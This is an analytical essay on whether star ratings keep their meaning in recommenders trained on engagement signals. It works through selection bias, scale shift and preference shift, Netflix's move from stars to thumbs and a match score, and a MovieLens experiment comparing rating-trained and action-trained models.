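# Whether rating scales keep their meaning in recommenders trained on engagement

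## Ratings, engagement signals and the ways a scale can change meaning

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to look through. The items might be films on a streaming service, products in a shop, or posts or short videos in a feed. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes recommendation as the "push" mode of finding information, in which the system initiates the interaction, and search as the "pull" mode, in which the user does. Without a query, a recommender needs other evidence of what the person would like. A common method is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's reaction to an item from the recorded reactions of many people to many items.

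Those reactions are either explicit ratings or engagement signals. An explicit rating is an answer a user gives on purpose about an item, such as a number of stars, a thumb up or down, or a reply to a survey question. An engagement signal is behaviour that the service records as a by-product of use, such as a click, minutes watched, a share, or a return visit the next day. Researchers also call these explicit and implicit feedback. Much of the early research relied on ratings, but behavioural data is far more plentiful, and many services now rank mainly on it while still collecting some ratings.

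Engagement affects which items people see, and so which items they can rate. Sometimes it also goes into the number that a service presents as a predicted rating, meaning a model's estimate of the explicit rating a user would give. A rating scale keeps its meaning under these conditions if the same number of stars still goes with the same opinion across the items, people and dates that someone wants to compare.

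### What stars and clicks can show

*Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, by Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, defines explicit feedback as a user's deliberate assessment of quality, and implicit feedback as any other behaviour from which a system can infer liking or disliking. The two differ more in practice than these definitions suggest. Hu, Koren and Volinsky encountered most of the differences in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, where they built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone. The records contain no clear negatives, because a viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. They are also uncertain evidence of liking, because a television may be on while the viewer is asleep.

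Unlike a higher rating, more viewing does not necessarily mean a stronger preference. Somebody may watch their favorite film once but watch a series they merely like every week. Hu and colleagues therefore record preference separately, as 1 if the person watched any of the show and 0 if not. The amount of viewing determines only how much weight that 1 or 0 has in training, using the formula 1 + 40 × (number of full viewings). Watching 70% of a show gives a weight of 29, watching it twice gives 81, and a show the person never watched is recorded as a 0 with a weight of 1. On this reading, watch time measures how sure one can be that the person likes the show at all, but is a poor measure of how much they like it.

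Explicit and implicit feedback overlap. Jannach and colleagues point out that someone who gives stars may be keeping a private record of what they have seen, without meaning to inform the system. Clicks, meanwhile, can be meant as feedback. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that many clicked on posts to get more like them, or skipped quickly to get fewer. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user tired of a repetitive feed skips videos she would normally enjoy. A model trained on skips would count that as dislike.

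### Stated and revealed preference

Economists have older terms for much the same contrast. A stated preference is what a person says they want or value when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites Samuelson (1938) for revealed preference and Kroes and Sheldon (1988) for stated preference. An explicit rating is a stated preference about one item. Treating a click as a sign of liking assumes that the click reveals a preference.

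*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the assumption that engagement reveals what users want fails even for a platform whose only aim is to please them. Its example is a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host may conclude that the guest wants a refill, while the guest is hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

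Kleinberg and colleagues' formal model gives each user an impulsive self and a deliberate one. After each item, with probability p, the impulsive self takes the next item automatically; otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability q that the deliberate self still gets something out of continuing. If the impulsive self played no part, longer sessions would point to a higher q, and so to happier users. When it does, longer sessions can also come from a higher p, and the extra items may leave the user worse off, so session length alone does not separate the two cases. Much of this depends on counting the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones, a choice the model's creators make openly. Someone who also gives weight to impulsive pleasures will find a smaller gap between engagement and the user's welfare.

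*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendation, compared the topics that 698 users had listed as interests with the topics they clicked on. For 77% of users, the category they read most was on their own list. Shuffling the lists among users still produced a match for 62%, presumably because a few categories are popular with nearly everybody. The full sets of listed and clicked categories overlapped little, with a mean Jaccard index (the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.23, against 0.16 after shuffling. Stated interests in this sample were related to reading, but less closely than the 77% suggests.

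A list of interests and a log of clicks are also rather different measures. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a closer comparison. Young adults had one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, and the researchers counted what they engaged with. The same people also divided a budget of coins among kinds of content according to how much of each they wanted in their feeds. A person showed a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. One minute of scrolling is weak evidence of anyone's revealed preference, but both measures concern the same content.

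Stated answers are not always better evidence than behaviour. Jannach and colleagues note that many people use stars to judge a film's quality, when a recommender needs to know whether they enjoyed it, and conclude that behaviour may be the more reliable guide. This objection has some force against film stars but much less against a survey question that asks about enjoyment directly. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), industry largely abandoned ratings because they were less effective at predicting user behaviour. This more common reason is weaker than it looks, because a test that scores success by behaviour will tend to favour behavioural inputs, whatever people want.

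Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, instead compared predictions with the ratings people later gave. MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, had asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. In 551 cases the member went on to rate the film at least a day later. Members' guesses correlated 0.69 with those ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained. Some of this could be because generous raters give high numbers both when guessing and when rating. But the guesses still correlated better, at 0.63 against 0.47 or less, after the researchers subtracted what the member's and the film's averages explain. On old films with very many ratings, the algorithms did as well as the members or better. So people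 know things about their own taste that the recorded data lacks, mostly where there is little data. That knowledge is hard to collect, since members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered.

### One model, two training targets

A training target is the quantity that a model learns to predict. The same model can have a rating as its target or an engagement signal, and the simplest place to see the difference is matrix factorisation, the method behind the leading entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting star ratings. In the version that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out, the score for user u and item i is

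f = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is how far the user's ratings tend to be above or below it, and bᵢ is the same for the item. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars higher than the average film, and a critical viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than the average person. The estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars before his tastes are considered. The last term accounts for tastes by multiplying two short lists of numbers of the same length, pᵤ for the user and qᵢ for the item, both learned from the data. Their product is large when the item has much of what the user likes.

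Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, fitted this one formula to two targets on MovieLens. For star ratings r they minimised the squared error, which up to a constant factor is

(r − f)²

For engagement they set y = 1 if the user took a positive action on a film and y = 0 if not. Positive actions were opening the film's details, adding it to a wishlist, or giving it four stars or more, so a little explicit feedback sits inside this target too. The score first passes through the function σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is then the log loss,

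−[y ln σ(f) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(f))]

In both cases a further term penalises large parameters, so that the model does not simply memorise its data.

One output estimates an average rating, and the other estimates the probability of an action. Suppose a large group of user–item pairs looks identical to the model. If their ratings average m, the mean squared error of a prediction f is the variance of the ratings plus (m − f)², which is smallest at f = m. If half the group gives five stars and half gives one, the best prediction is 3, even though nobody gave that rating. If a share π of the group takes the action, the mean log loss at output s is −π ln s − (1 − π) ln(1 − s), and setting its derivative to zero gives s = π. This loss doesn't depend on whether people were glad afterwards that they took the action.

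The two numbers also describe different groups of people. Koren and colleagues sum the squared error over known ratings only, so a predicted rating is an average among people who rated. An action target has a value for every item the service displayed, including the many that users ignored.

In an invented ranking example, video A has a predicted rating of 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 20% chance that the viewer finishes it. Video B has a predicted rating of 3.1 and a 60% chance of being finished. A might be a demanding documentary that few people start in the right mood, and B a clip that is easy to leave running. A service can combine the two numbers in a weighted sum. "Rescaled" below means that 1 to 5 stars become 0 to 1, so A has 0.9 and B has 0.525.

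| Score used for ranking | Video A | Video B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 4.6 | 3.1 | A |
| Chance of finishing | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.6 × rescaled rating + 0.4 × chance of finishing | 0.62 | 0.555 | A |
| 0.4 × rescaled rating + 0.6 × chance of finishing | 0.48 | 0.57 | B |
| 0.4 × rating in stars + 0.6 × chance of finishing | 1.96 | 1.60 | A |
| Rating in stars × chance of finishing | 0.92 | 1.86 | B |

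With rescaled ratings, A ranks first once the weight on the rating passes about 0.52. With plain stars, the threshold is about 0.21, because a difference of 1.5 stars is a larger number than the same difference rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. The weights therefore have no meaning apart from the units. The weighted sum, such as 0.57 for video B, also doesn't estimate anything a user could confirm or deny.

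In one of their recommenders, Zhao and colleagues put the predictions on a common scale by converting each one to a percentile of past recommendations. An algorithm then learned the weights from live use, with a positive action as the reward. The recommender combines ratings and engagement in its inputs, but its output again estimates the chance of an action.

### What goes into a reported rating

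To say how a rating can lose its meaning one needs a model of how it comes about. Write

r = g(v, c) + ε

where v is the person's evaluation of the item, g is how that person uses the scale, c is the context in which they answer, and ε is noise. A service records r only if it showed the item and the person then consumed it and rated it. Write O = 1 when all of that happened and O = 0 otherwise. A model trained on ratings estimates E[r | x, O = 1], the average rating among recorded cases with the same features x, where x stands for whatever the model has on the user and the item.

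Chen and colleagues use a simpler, related model. They split a rating into the film's common appeal, its match with the individual member, the member's generosity with the scale, and noise from the occasion, including the member's mood and company that evening. Appeal and match belong to v, and generosity belongs to g.

Even without a recommender, a rating is not a pure measure of v. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) describe how a respondent must interpret the question and recall relevant information before answering, and the answer can shift at either step. The best-known demonstration concerns the numbers printed on the scale. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales*, had a representative sample of German adults rate their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value between 0 and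 5. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose a value between −5 and 0, the same half of the scale. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* relays the explanation that a 0 at the bottom suggests merely an absence of success; −5 presumably suggests something worse. People's lives did not differ between the two versions, so the whole difference lies in g and c.

*The Impact of Temporal Distance on Online Ratings* (2026) finds, from 753,806 hotel reviews and a randomised experiment, that the delay between a stay and its review also raises ratings, by an amount that follows a U-shape over time. A service that changes when it asks for reviews may therefore change its average score without changing what it offers.

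Chen and colleagues looked at 1,444 cases in which a MovieLens member rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings correlated at 0.86 and were identical 49% of the time, which is fairly stable for a half-star scale. Since the film did not change, the differences must come from the member or the occasion. After three years, these differences combine noise with real changes of mind and changes in how the member uses the stars.

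### Four ways to lose the meaning

If the noise averages out among the recorded ratings, the quantity that a rating model estimates can be written as a sum over all possible evaluations and contexts:

E[r | x, O = 1] = Σ g(v, c) · P(v, c | x) · P(O = 1 | v, c, x) / P(O = 1 | x)

Each part of this equation can change independently. On the left, a service can replace r with another quantity. On the right, the change can be in the chance that a rating is recorded, in the function g and the contexts in which people answer, or in the evaluations themselves.

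In an invented example, a hundred people have seen a film. Fifty love it and would give it 5 stars, and fifty find it poor and would give it 2, so the average would be 3.5 if they all rated it. The service later shows 4.25 for the film.

One possible cause is a replaced target. Suppose the service now predicts whether viewers finish the film, and displays the result on the old scale by mapping 0% to one star and 100% to five. If 81.25% of viewers finish, the display reads 4.25. Nobody's opinion or rating has changed, but the stars now show a completion rate. Jannach and colleagues mention a less visible version, the popular shortcut of entering every implicit action into the database as a four-star rating, and warn that such entries soon swamp the real ratings because there are so many of them.

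Alternatively, the rated sample may have changed. If the service records a rating from 30% of the people who love the film and 10% of those who do not, it holds fifteen 5s and five 2s, which average 4.25. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the items or people that get rated differ systematically from those that do not. The last factor in the equation cancels if the chance of a recorded rating is the same for every v and c, given x, but it usually is not the same. MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they expected to give five stars, against 0.6% of those they expected to give one star. These figures are based on expectations, not evaluations after viewing, but they suggest that people are more likely to rate films they like, and a seventeenfold difference could distort an average substantially.

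Engagement matters here because O = 1 requires that the service showed the item. A ranking trained on clicks determines which users see an item, which affects who can rate it and what the rating model learns next. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output influences the data for its next round of training. Ratings of randomly chosen items, which Yahoo! Music once collected, can be used to measure and correct for part of the bias.

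The 4.25 could also come from scale shift, a change in how people turn the same opinion into a number. If the fifty who find the film poor still do, but now press 3.5 instead of 2, the average is (5 + 3.5)/2 = 4.25. New labels on the stars could cause this, as could a high predicted rating displayed next to the question. A change of context also counts as scale shift, since it changes the rating without changing v. If scale shift adds the same amount to every rating, it invalidates comparisons between dates but preserves the order of the films. If it affects some films or some people more than others, the order becomes unreliable too.

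Finally, half of the people who disliked the film may have come to like it. Seventy-five 5s and twenty-five 2s average 4.25. This is preference shift, a change in the opinion itself. Unlike in the other cases, every rating is still an accurate report of what the person thinks at the time, but the scale no longer works as a fixed measure of the recommender. If months of recommendations helped to form the taste that the ratings now express, a rise in ratings does not show that the service got better at finding what people originally wanted. *Solutions to preference manipulation* similarly argues that when models retrain repeatedly, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether the system has taught them to behave as its objective rewards.

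The average alone doesn't show which of these causes is at work, and in a live service several may operate at once, sometimes in opposite directions. In an early attempt to separate scale shift from preference shift, Koren and colleagues let bᵤ and pᵤ in the factorisation model vary over time. A change in bᵤ represents a user who used to give an average film four stars and now gives it three. They list some possible reasons: the user's scale drifts, people rate relative to what they have rated recently, or another member of the household has taken over the account. A change in pᵤ represents a fan of psychological thrillers becoming a fan of crime dramas.

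This works well enough for predicting the next rating, but it is less reliable as an account of what changed in the person. bᵤ changes in the same way whether someone has come to enjoy all films a little less or enjoys them as much as ever but has become stricter with the stars. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ratings.

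## Netflix: from predicted stars to a match score based on viewing

When Netflix mainly sent DVDs by post, its recommender tried to predict how many stars, from 1 to 5, a member would give a film after watching it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, writing from inside the company in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), explain that this was partly because Netflix lacked other data. A star rating recorded a member's opinion of a film and was also the main sign Netflix received that the member had watched it. Streaming later gave the company a far better record of viewing, so it needed the stars only for the opinion.

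### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict star ratings 10% more accurately than its own algorithm, Cinematch. It released about 100 million dated ratings that some 480,000 members had given to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Teams had to predict other ratings that Netflix had withheld, and Netflix scored them by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual stars. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of about 1.05 stars, and Cinematch's error was about 0.95. The team that won in 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, had an error of 0.857, 10.06% lower than Cinematch's.

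Members' behaviour helped to produce these predictions. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, compared a plain factorisation model with one that also used the list of films each member had rated, regardless of how many stars they gave. With 100 factors per film, the list reduced the error from 0.9025 to 0.8924. Letting members' habits and tastes vary by date reduced it further, to 0.8805. Choosing which films to rate is a kind of engagement signal, but using it as an input did not change what the output meant. The model still predicted stars, and anyone could check its predictions against the stars members gave.

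The check covered only ratings that members had chosen to give. In the journal version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren notes that about 99% of possible member-film pairs had no rating. A team could win without knowing anything about how members would have rated the films they hadn't rated, or whether they would have wanted to watch them.

### The jump in early 2004

The contest data also contain a puzzle about the stars themselves. In early 2004, about 1,500 days after the first rating in the dataset, the average rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren considered three explanations:

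- Netflix had become better at matching people with films, through a better algorithm or a better interface. Cinematch's suggestions drove 60% of rentals, so an improvement there could have had a large effect on what people saw and rated.
- People had started to give higher ratings in general, perhaps because Netflix had reworded the labels on the stars. Five stars now meant "loved it". If they had once meant something like "superb movie", the bar for five stars would have been higher. Koren offers this change of labels as a hypothesis, without a record that it took place.
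- Most members in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and these newcomers may have been less discerning than the early adopters.

The last explanation doesn't hold, because members who had been rating since before 2003 also show a strong jump. To compare the other two, Koren used a factorisation model whose parameters could change over time and split its predictions into a baseline and an interaction part. The baseline is the average rating plus the member's and the film's usual deviations from it, and the interaction part is the match between the member's tastes and the film. Better matching should raise the interaction part, while everyone becoming more generous should raise the baseline.

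The interaction part climbed steadily from early 2004, while the baseline made a single, smaller jump at about day 1,500. Koren concluded that matching had been improving and that something else had also shifted the rating scale, but that identifying it would require more information about the circumstances.

The first of these changes would not alter what the stars mean, since people who see films that suit them better should give higher ratings. The second would be a scale shift. The baseline doesn't fully separate the two, because it includes each film's general popularity. It would also rise if a new interface led members towards films that nearly everyone likes, even if no one used the stars differently. The suddenness of the jump suggests that Netflix changed something at that time, either the labels or another part of the site.

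If the labels did change, four stars meant something different in 2003 than in 2005, and a model that pooled the ratings without dates would predict a mixture of the two meanings. Not all of the rise of about 0.2 stars could then be treated as evidence of better recommendations.

Koren found a clearer case of selection in the same data, where films received higher ratings the older they were. Among films first rated at least 1,500 days earlier, which accounted for about 44 million ratings, the interaction part kept rising with age but the baseline did not. He took this to mean that people will watch a new film even if it doesn't particularly suit them, but choose an old one more carefully. A film's average rating can therefore rise over the years without anyone changing their mind about it.

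### Ranking by what members will watch

After the contest, Netflix's engineers came to think that an accurate predicted rating was not enough to rank films. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, wrote that ranking by predicted rating can fill a list with niche or unfamiliar titles and leave out titles that a member would want to watch but would not rate highly. They proposed balancing the predicted rating against popularity, since people are on average most likely to watch what most others are watching. They said their aim was to recommend what each member was most likely to "play and enjoy", but a predicted rating mainly reflects how much a member would enjoy a title, rather than whether they would play it.

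Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that by 2015 Netflix had much better ways to help people find videos than focusing on a high predicted star rating. The company tested a new algorithm on a random group of members, usually for two to six months, and compared their hours of viewing and their cancellations with those of a control group. The Prize algorithms still predicted ratings, but Netflix now treated the predictions as "evidence", information to help a member decide about a title, along with the synopsis, the cast and any awards. For a time, the stars on the screen were still an estimate of a rating, but other signals increasingly determined the order of the titles, so a member could find a three-star film near the front of a row.

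### Thumbs and the match score

In 2017 Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* announced two separate changes. Members would rate titles with a thumb up or down instead of stars, and each title would show a "% Match" instead of predicted stars. Netflix described the match score as a prediction of what the member might enjoy watching, based solely on its algorithms' analysis of that member's "viewing habits and behavior".

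Netflix said it replaced the stars because many members misunderstood them. On shopping and review sites, the stars beside a product are an average of everyone's reviews, and members assumed the same of Netflix, where the number was personal. BGR's *What Netflix Ratings Really Mean, And How They Work* explained that five stars next to *Breaking Bad* meant that people with tastes similar to the member's were fans of it. The misunderstanding could have affected the ratings members gave, because a person who believes they are contributing to a public average may judge a film as a critic would and give fewer stars to something they enjoyed. Netflix did not publish how many members were confused, or whether the confusion changed their ratings.

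Netflix tested thumbs with hundreds of thousands of members in 2016 and received three times as many ratings as with stars, according to Samuelson (2017), *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*. More ratings are useful to a recommender, but each thumb carries less detail than a star rating. Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, asked paid respondents to rate street scenes, artworks and animated animal pictures on a two-point scale, a five-point scale or a continuous slider. Each person rated 80 items and then chose between the items in 20 pairs. Slider ratings best predicted an individual's own choices. Two-point ratings best predicted the group's overall ranking but were poor at predicting individual choices, which is what Netflix needs them for. However, respondents had to answer every question, so the two-point scale could not attract extra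 ratings, the main advantage Netflix reported for thumbs. Three times as many thumbs may still be more useful than the stars they replaced.

A thumb also differs from a star rating because it is partly an instruction. According to Netflix, a thumb up means that the member likes a title and wants similar suggestions, and a thumb down means that Netflix should stop suggesting it. A viewer who admired a harrowing war film and does not want another one this month could have given it five stars, but no thumb rating clearly fits.

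Journalists interpreted the match score in different ways. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* treated it as a probability: a fan of *30 Rock* might be 95% likely to laugh at *Unbreakable Kimmy Schmidt*. Samuelson described it as how compatible a title was with the viewer's watching habits. The announcement supports either reading, because Netflix did not define an outcome that should follow 95 times in 100. A member who saw a prediction of four stars and then gave two knew that the prediction had been wrong. Without a definition, a 95% match followed by a thumbs down could be an error, one of the expected five in a hundred, or a correct statement about the member's habits.

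### Whether viewing is the truer signal

According to Tubefilter, Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice-president of product, defended the change by saying, "What you do versus what you say you like are different things." His example was a member who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler comedy, but would watch the comedy ten times more often. Yellin asked which of these facts was more powerful.

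This was an illustration, not a finding, and both star ratings could still be accurate. The member may think the documentary is excellent and the comedy is all right, but want something easy on most evenings. The tenfold difference is a good reason to put comedies on her home page, but it does not show that she was wrong about either film, because her stars were not meant to predict how often she would watch.

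Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give a better argument for viewing. Netflix depends on subscriptions that members can easily cancel, so they think maximising revenue comes close to maximising the value members get. They also found that more viewing went together with fewer cancellations. This partly answers the objection Kleinberg and colleagues raise with their bowl of potato chips. Someone may let the next episode play on impulse, but keeping a subscription for another year is usually a more considered choice, although some people just forget to cancel.

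Changes in cancellation rates are small and therefore hard to detect. In a test where half the members stay, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that Netflix would need about two million members in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. They report more tests that increased viewing without a detectable effect on retention than tests that improved both. Many decisions must therefore rest on viewing, which also needs interpretation. They say that counting hours gives far too much credit to series with many seasons, while counting different titles watched probably favours films too much. The viewing data don't determine the right balance between the two.

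Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes more recent research in which Netflix's current recommender outperformed a matrix factorisation system similar to the Prize winner and led people to watch a greater variety of titles. But the two systems differ in much more than whether they predict stars or viewing. Isolating that choice would require giving comparable people rankings trained on each target and asking how they liked them, as researchers at MovieLens later did.

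The other reading of the 2017 change is that Netflix replaced an estimate of quality with an estimate of how likely someone was to watch. This seems largely right for the displayed number. Netflix made the change openly, with a new symbol and a new name, so nobody had reason to think that an 80% match was a four-star rating in another form. But the company still presented the score as a prediction of enjoyment, although the evidence it named was viewing.

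Replacing stars with thumbs may also have brought ratings closer to viewing. Sengupta and colleagues, citing press reports of what Netflix spokespeople said, write that one purpose was to flatten the distinction between "guilty pleasures" and "great films", so that ratings would correlate better with continued viewing. In Yellin's example, the documentary got five stars and the comedy three, but both would probably get a thumbs up. A higher correlation between ratings and viewing after such a change is partly a result of the new scale, so it is poor evidence that viewing had captured people's opinions all along.

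### Ratings at Netflix in 2025 and 2026

Netflix later restored some of the lost detail. *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* introduced a double thumbs up for titles that members love, bringing the number of possible answers to three.

The match score fared worse. In January 2024, the Australian Financial Review's *Netflix reels in viewers with three-word hooks* (2024), a reprint from *The New York Times*, described it as "a bit confounding to most members" and probably on its way out. Two undated versions of a help page are consistent with that report. In one, *How to rate TV shows and movies*, Netflix explains that the percentage shows how closely a title matches the member's profile. In the other, presumably later, Netflix omits the percentage and tells members they may see a double thumb icon on titles it considers a good match for them. Netflix thus uses the same symbol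 for a prediction and for a member's own strongest rating, as it did with the stars. Both versions also describe a "Most Liked" label for the titles with the most positive ratings, which is close to the public verdict that many members once took the stars to be.

Members can now also state a preference before they watch. Cobb (2026) reported in *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* that the company added a feature called AI Discover on November 3, 2026. According to Slashdot's *Netflix Launches First AI-Branded Content Recommendations Feature on TVs* (2026), the feature combines viewing history, preferences and current trends with themes that the member selects, such as "Something Light". By choosing a theme, members can tell Netflix what they want this evening, which they couldn't do with stars or thumbs, but they aren't judging a title they have seen.

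Netflix still uses thumbs ratings in its ordinary recommendations. In the TV layout it introduced in 2025, it updates suggestions as members browse, using actions such as watching a trailer or giving a thumbs rating. In its general explanation of the recommender, Netflix describes the aim in two ways. It first writes that it estimates how likely a member is to enjoy a title, and later that it uses what people start, finish and rate to improve its prediction of what they are "most likely to watch".

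Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, describe how the company can turn these signals into a training target. The ultimate goal is retention, but they consider it impractical to optimise directly, so they score each recommendation with a "proxy reward". In their simplest example, the reward depends on whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs up. A model learns to choose recommendations that earn a high reward. If it succeeds but a live test shows no gain in measures of long-term satisfaction, the engineers can revise the reward, so the weight given to a thumbs up can change with the results of such tests.

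Some signals, such as a play or a skip, can arrive immediately, but a member may take weeks to finish a series, and not everyone who finishes one rates it. Pan and colleagues predict the missing feedback from the feedback they have, including early viewing patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1 point for playing a series, 1 for finishing it and 2 for a thumb up. If a member does all three, the reward is 4. If another member finishes the series without rating it, and the model predicts a 60% chance of a thumb up, the reward is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. If that member in fact regretted the time spent, an honest rating would have reduced the reward to 2.

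Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted thumbs contain no information beyond the observed feedback. They find a reward that includes a thumb easier to reason about than a complicated function of viewing, and they note that the predictions can help adjust for biases in how people give feedback. How well that adjustment works depends on whether people who press thumbs have similar opinions to people with similar viewing who do not. For a member who never rates anything, the thumb in the reward is an estimate based on that member's behaviour and other people's thumbs.

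## MovieLens: a field experiment with rating-trained and action-trained recommenders

Netflix's history can't show what the change of target did by itself, because too much else changed there in the same years. Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly on MovieLens in 2017, using the rating-trained and action-trained versions of their matrix factorisation model to choose films for different random groups of members.

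MovieLens suits this test because people mostly use it to rate films, which gave both models enough data. The site does not stream films, and Chen and colleagues explain that members use ratings to record what they have watched elsewhere. Someone who rates a film as soon as it appears on the page has therefore usually seen it already, which affects how to interpret the results.

### How the experiment worked

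Between February and August 2017, MovieLens invited members to try a new recommender. It randomly assigned each person who accepted to one of six recommenders and kept them on it, though they could return to their old one at any time. Zhao and colleagues analyzed the first month of use for the 1,508 people who had joined at least a month before the analysis, about 250 per recommender. They found no significant difference in activity between the groups during the month before joining.

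The front page showed a row of eight recommended films, and members who clicked "see more" saw explore pages with 24 recommendations each. Positive actions included rating a film 4 or higher. The researchers also counted negative actions, which were rating a film 3.5 or lower and clicking "not interested".

The rating-trained and action-trained models had the same number of factors and the same training algorithm, and the researchers retrained both every week on the past year of activity across the site. The training examples differed because only the action target covers films that the site displayed but members ignored. That year contained about 2.1 million ratings, compared with about 52 million film displays and 2 million positive actions. The experiment therefore compares combinations of target and training data, which is the choice a real service faces, but it does not isolate the effect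 of the loss function.

The other four recommenders used both models' predictions as inputs. Three blended the predictions to attract positive actions, and one tried to bring members back to the site.

| What the recommender aimed at | Front-page views | Explore-page views | Positive action rate | Negative action rate | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 9.64 | 41.8 | 0.074 | 0.0198 | 2.89 |
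| Positive actions | 13.1* | 72.6* | 0.147* | 0.0521* | 3.03 |
| Positive actions, from both predictions | 14.1* | 48.4 | 0.133* | 0.0485* | 3.00 |
| The same, plus recency and popularity | 13.9* | 63.8* | 0.125* | 0.0471* | 2.78 |
| The same four inputs, adjusted to what the member had been shown | 9.63 | 41.4 | 0.140* | 0.0605* | 3.17 |
| A return visit within a week | 10.5 | 35.2 | 0.101 | 0.0405* | 2.62 |

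The views are averages per member over the month. The action rates are the share of front-page views on which the member took such an action on at least one of the eight recommended films. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the rating-trained recommender after correcting for the number of tests.

### More actions of both kinds

With the rating-trained recommender, members took a positive action on about 74 of every thousand front-page views and a negative action on about 20. With the action-trained recommender, the figures were 147 and 52, so positive actions were about twice as frequent and negative ones about 2.6 times as frequent. Members with the action-trained recommender also viewed 74% more explore pages. The negative action rate on explore pages was 0.330, compared with 0.175 for the rating-trained recommender. The positive action rate there averaged 0.658 across the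 experiment and did not differ significantly between the two.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on actions engages people more but is less precise, probably because actions are a noisier sign of what people like. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on actions learns to recommend films that members have already watched but not yet rated. High ratings made up about 47% of the positive actions participants took during the experiment, and people mostly rate films they have seen. Members would give some of these films a 4 and others a 3, so both action rates would rise even if the films suited them just as well as before. But this should also raise positive actions on the explore pages, where the researchers found no significant increase, so lower precision probably explains at least part of the result.

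The cut-off may also make the negative actions look worse than they were. A 3.5 counts as negative, although many people would give that rating to a film they mildly enjoyed. By this definition, 55% of all the ratings participants entered were negative. Each group's average star rating for recommended films would have been a more informative comparison, but it was not among the measures.

Ranking films by predicted rating tends to put films with overestimated ratings at the top. In Chen and colleagues' data from 2023 and 2024, among films that members later rated, those for which MovieLens had predicted five stars averaged 3.8, slightly less than the 4.0 for films with a prediction of four and a half. A model that estimates ratings fairly well across the whole catalogue can therefore still be poor at choosing the top eight films.

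### Browsing and satisfaction

Members rated their agreement with the statement that, overall, they were satisfied with the recent recommendations. The average was 2.89 for the rating-trained recommender and 3.03 for the action-trained one, which is not a significant difference. Each average comes from only about 60 answers. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, as is common on a five-point scale, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, so satisfaction with the action-trained recommender could have been from about 0.2 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The result is weak evidence that the two were equally satisfying, and it does not support the idea that training on actions made people less satisfied.

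The main reason for caution about the action-trained recommender is a separate analysis in which Zhao and colleagues used members' activity to predict their satisfaction. With other activity held constant, people who viewed more explore pages were less satisfied. The coefficient on the logarithm of page views was −0.446, with a standard error of 0.152. Taken at face value, the 74% increase in browsing would correspond to about 22% lower odds of a more satisfied answer. People who took more negative actions were also less satisfied, but that relationship was not statistically significant.

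This analysis compares people who chose to browse different amounts, so it does not show that browsing made anyone less satisfied. Members who find nothing they want may keep turning pages, and members who are hard to please may browse more whatever the site offers. In the random comparison, the action-trained group browsed far more and was, if anything, slightly more satisfied, which also doesn't fit a simple causal reading. The correlation does show that extra page views are a poor sign of a happy user. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) cite the experiment among their evidence that engagement drives long-term satisfaction, a claim that goes well beyond the experiment's results.

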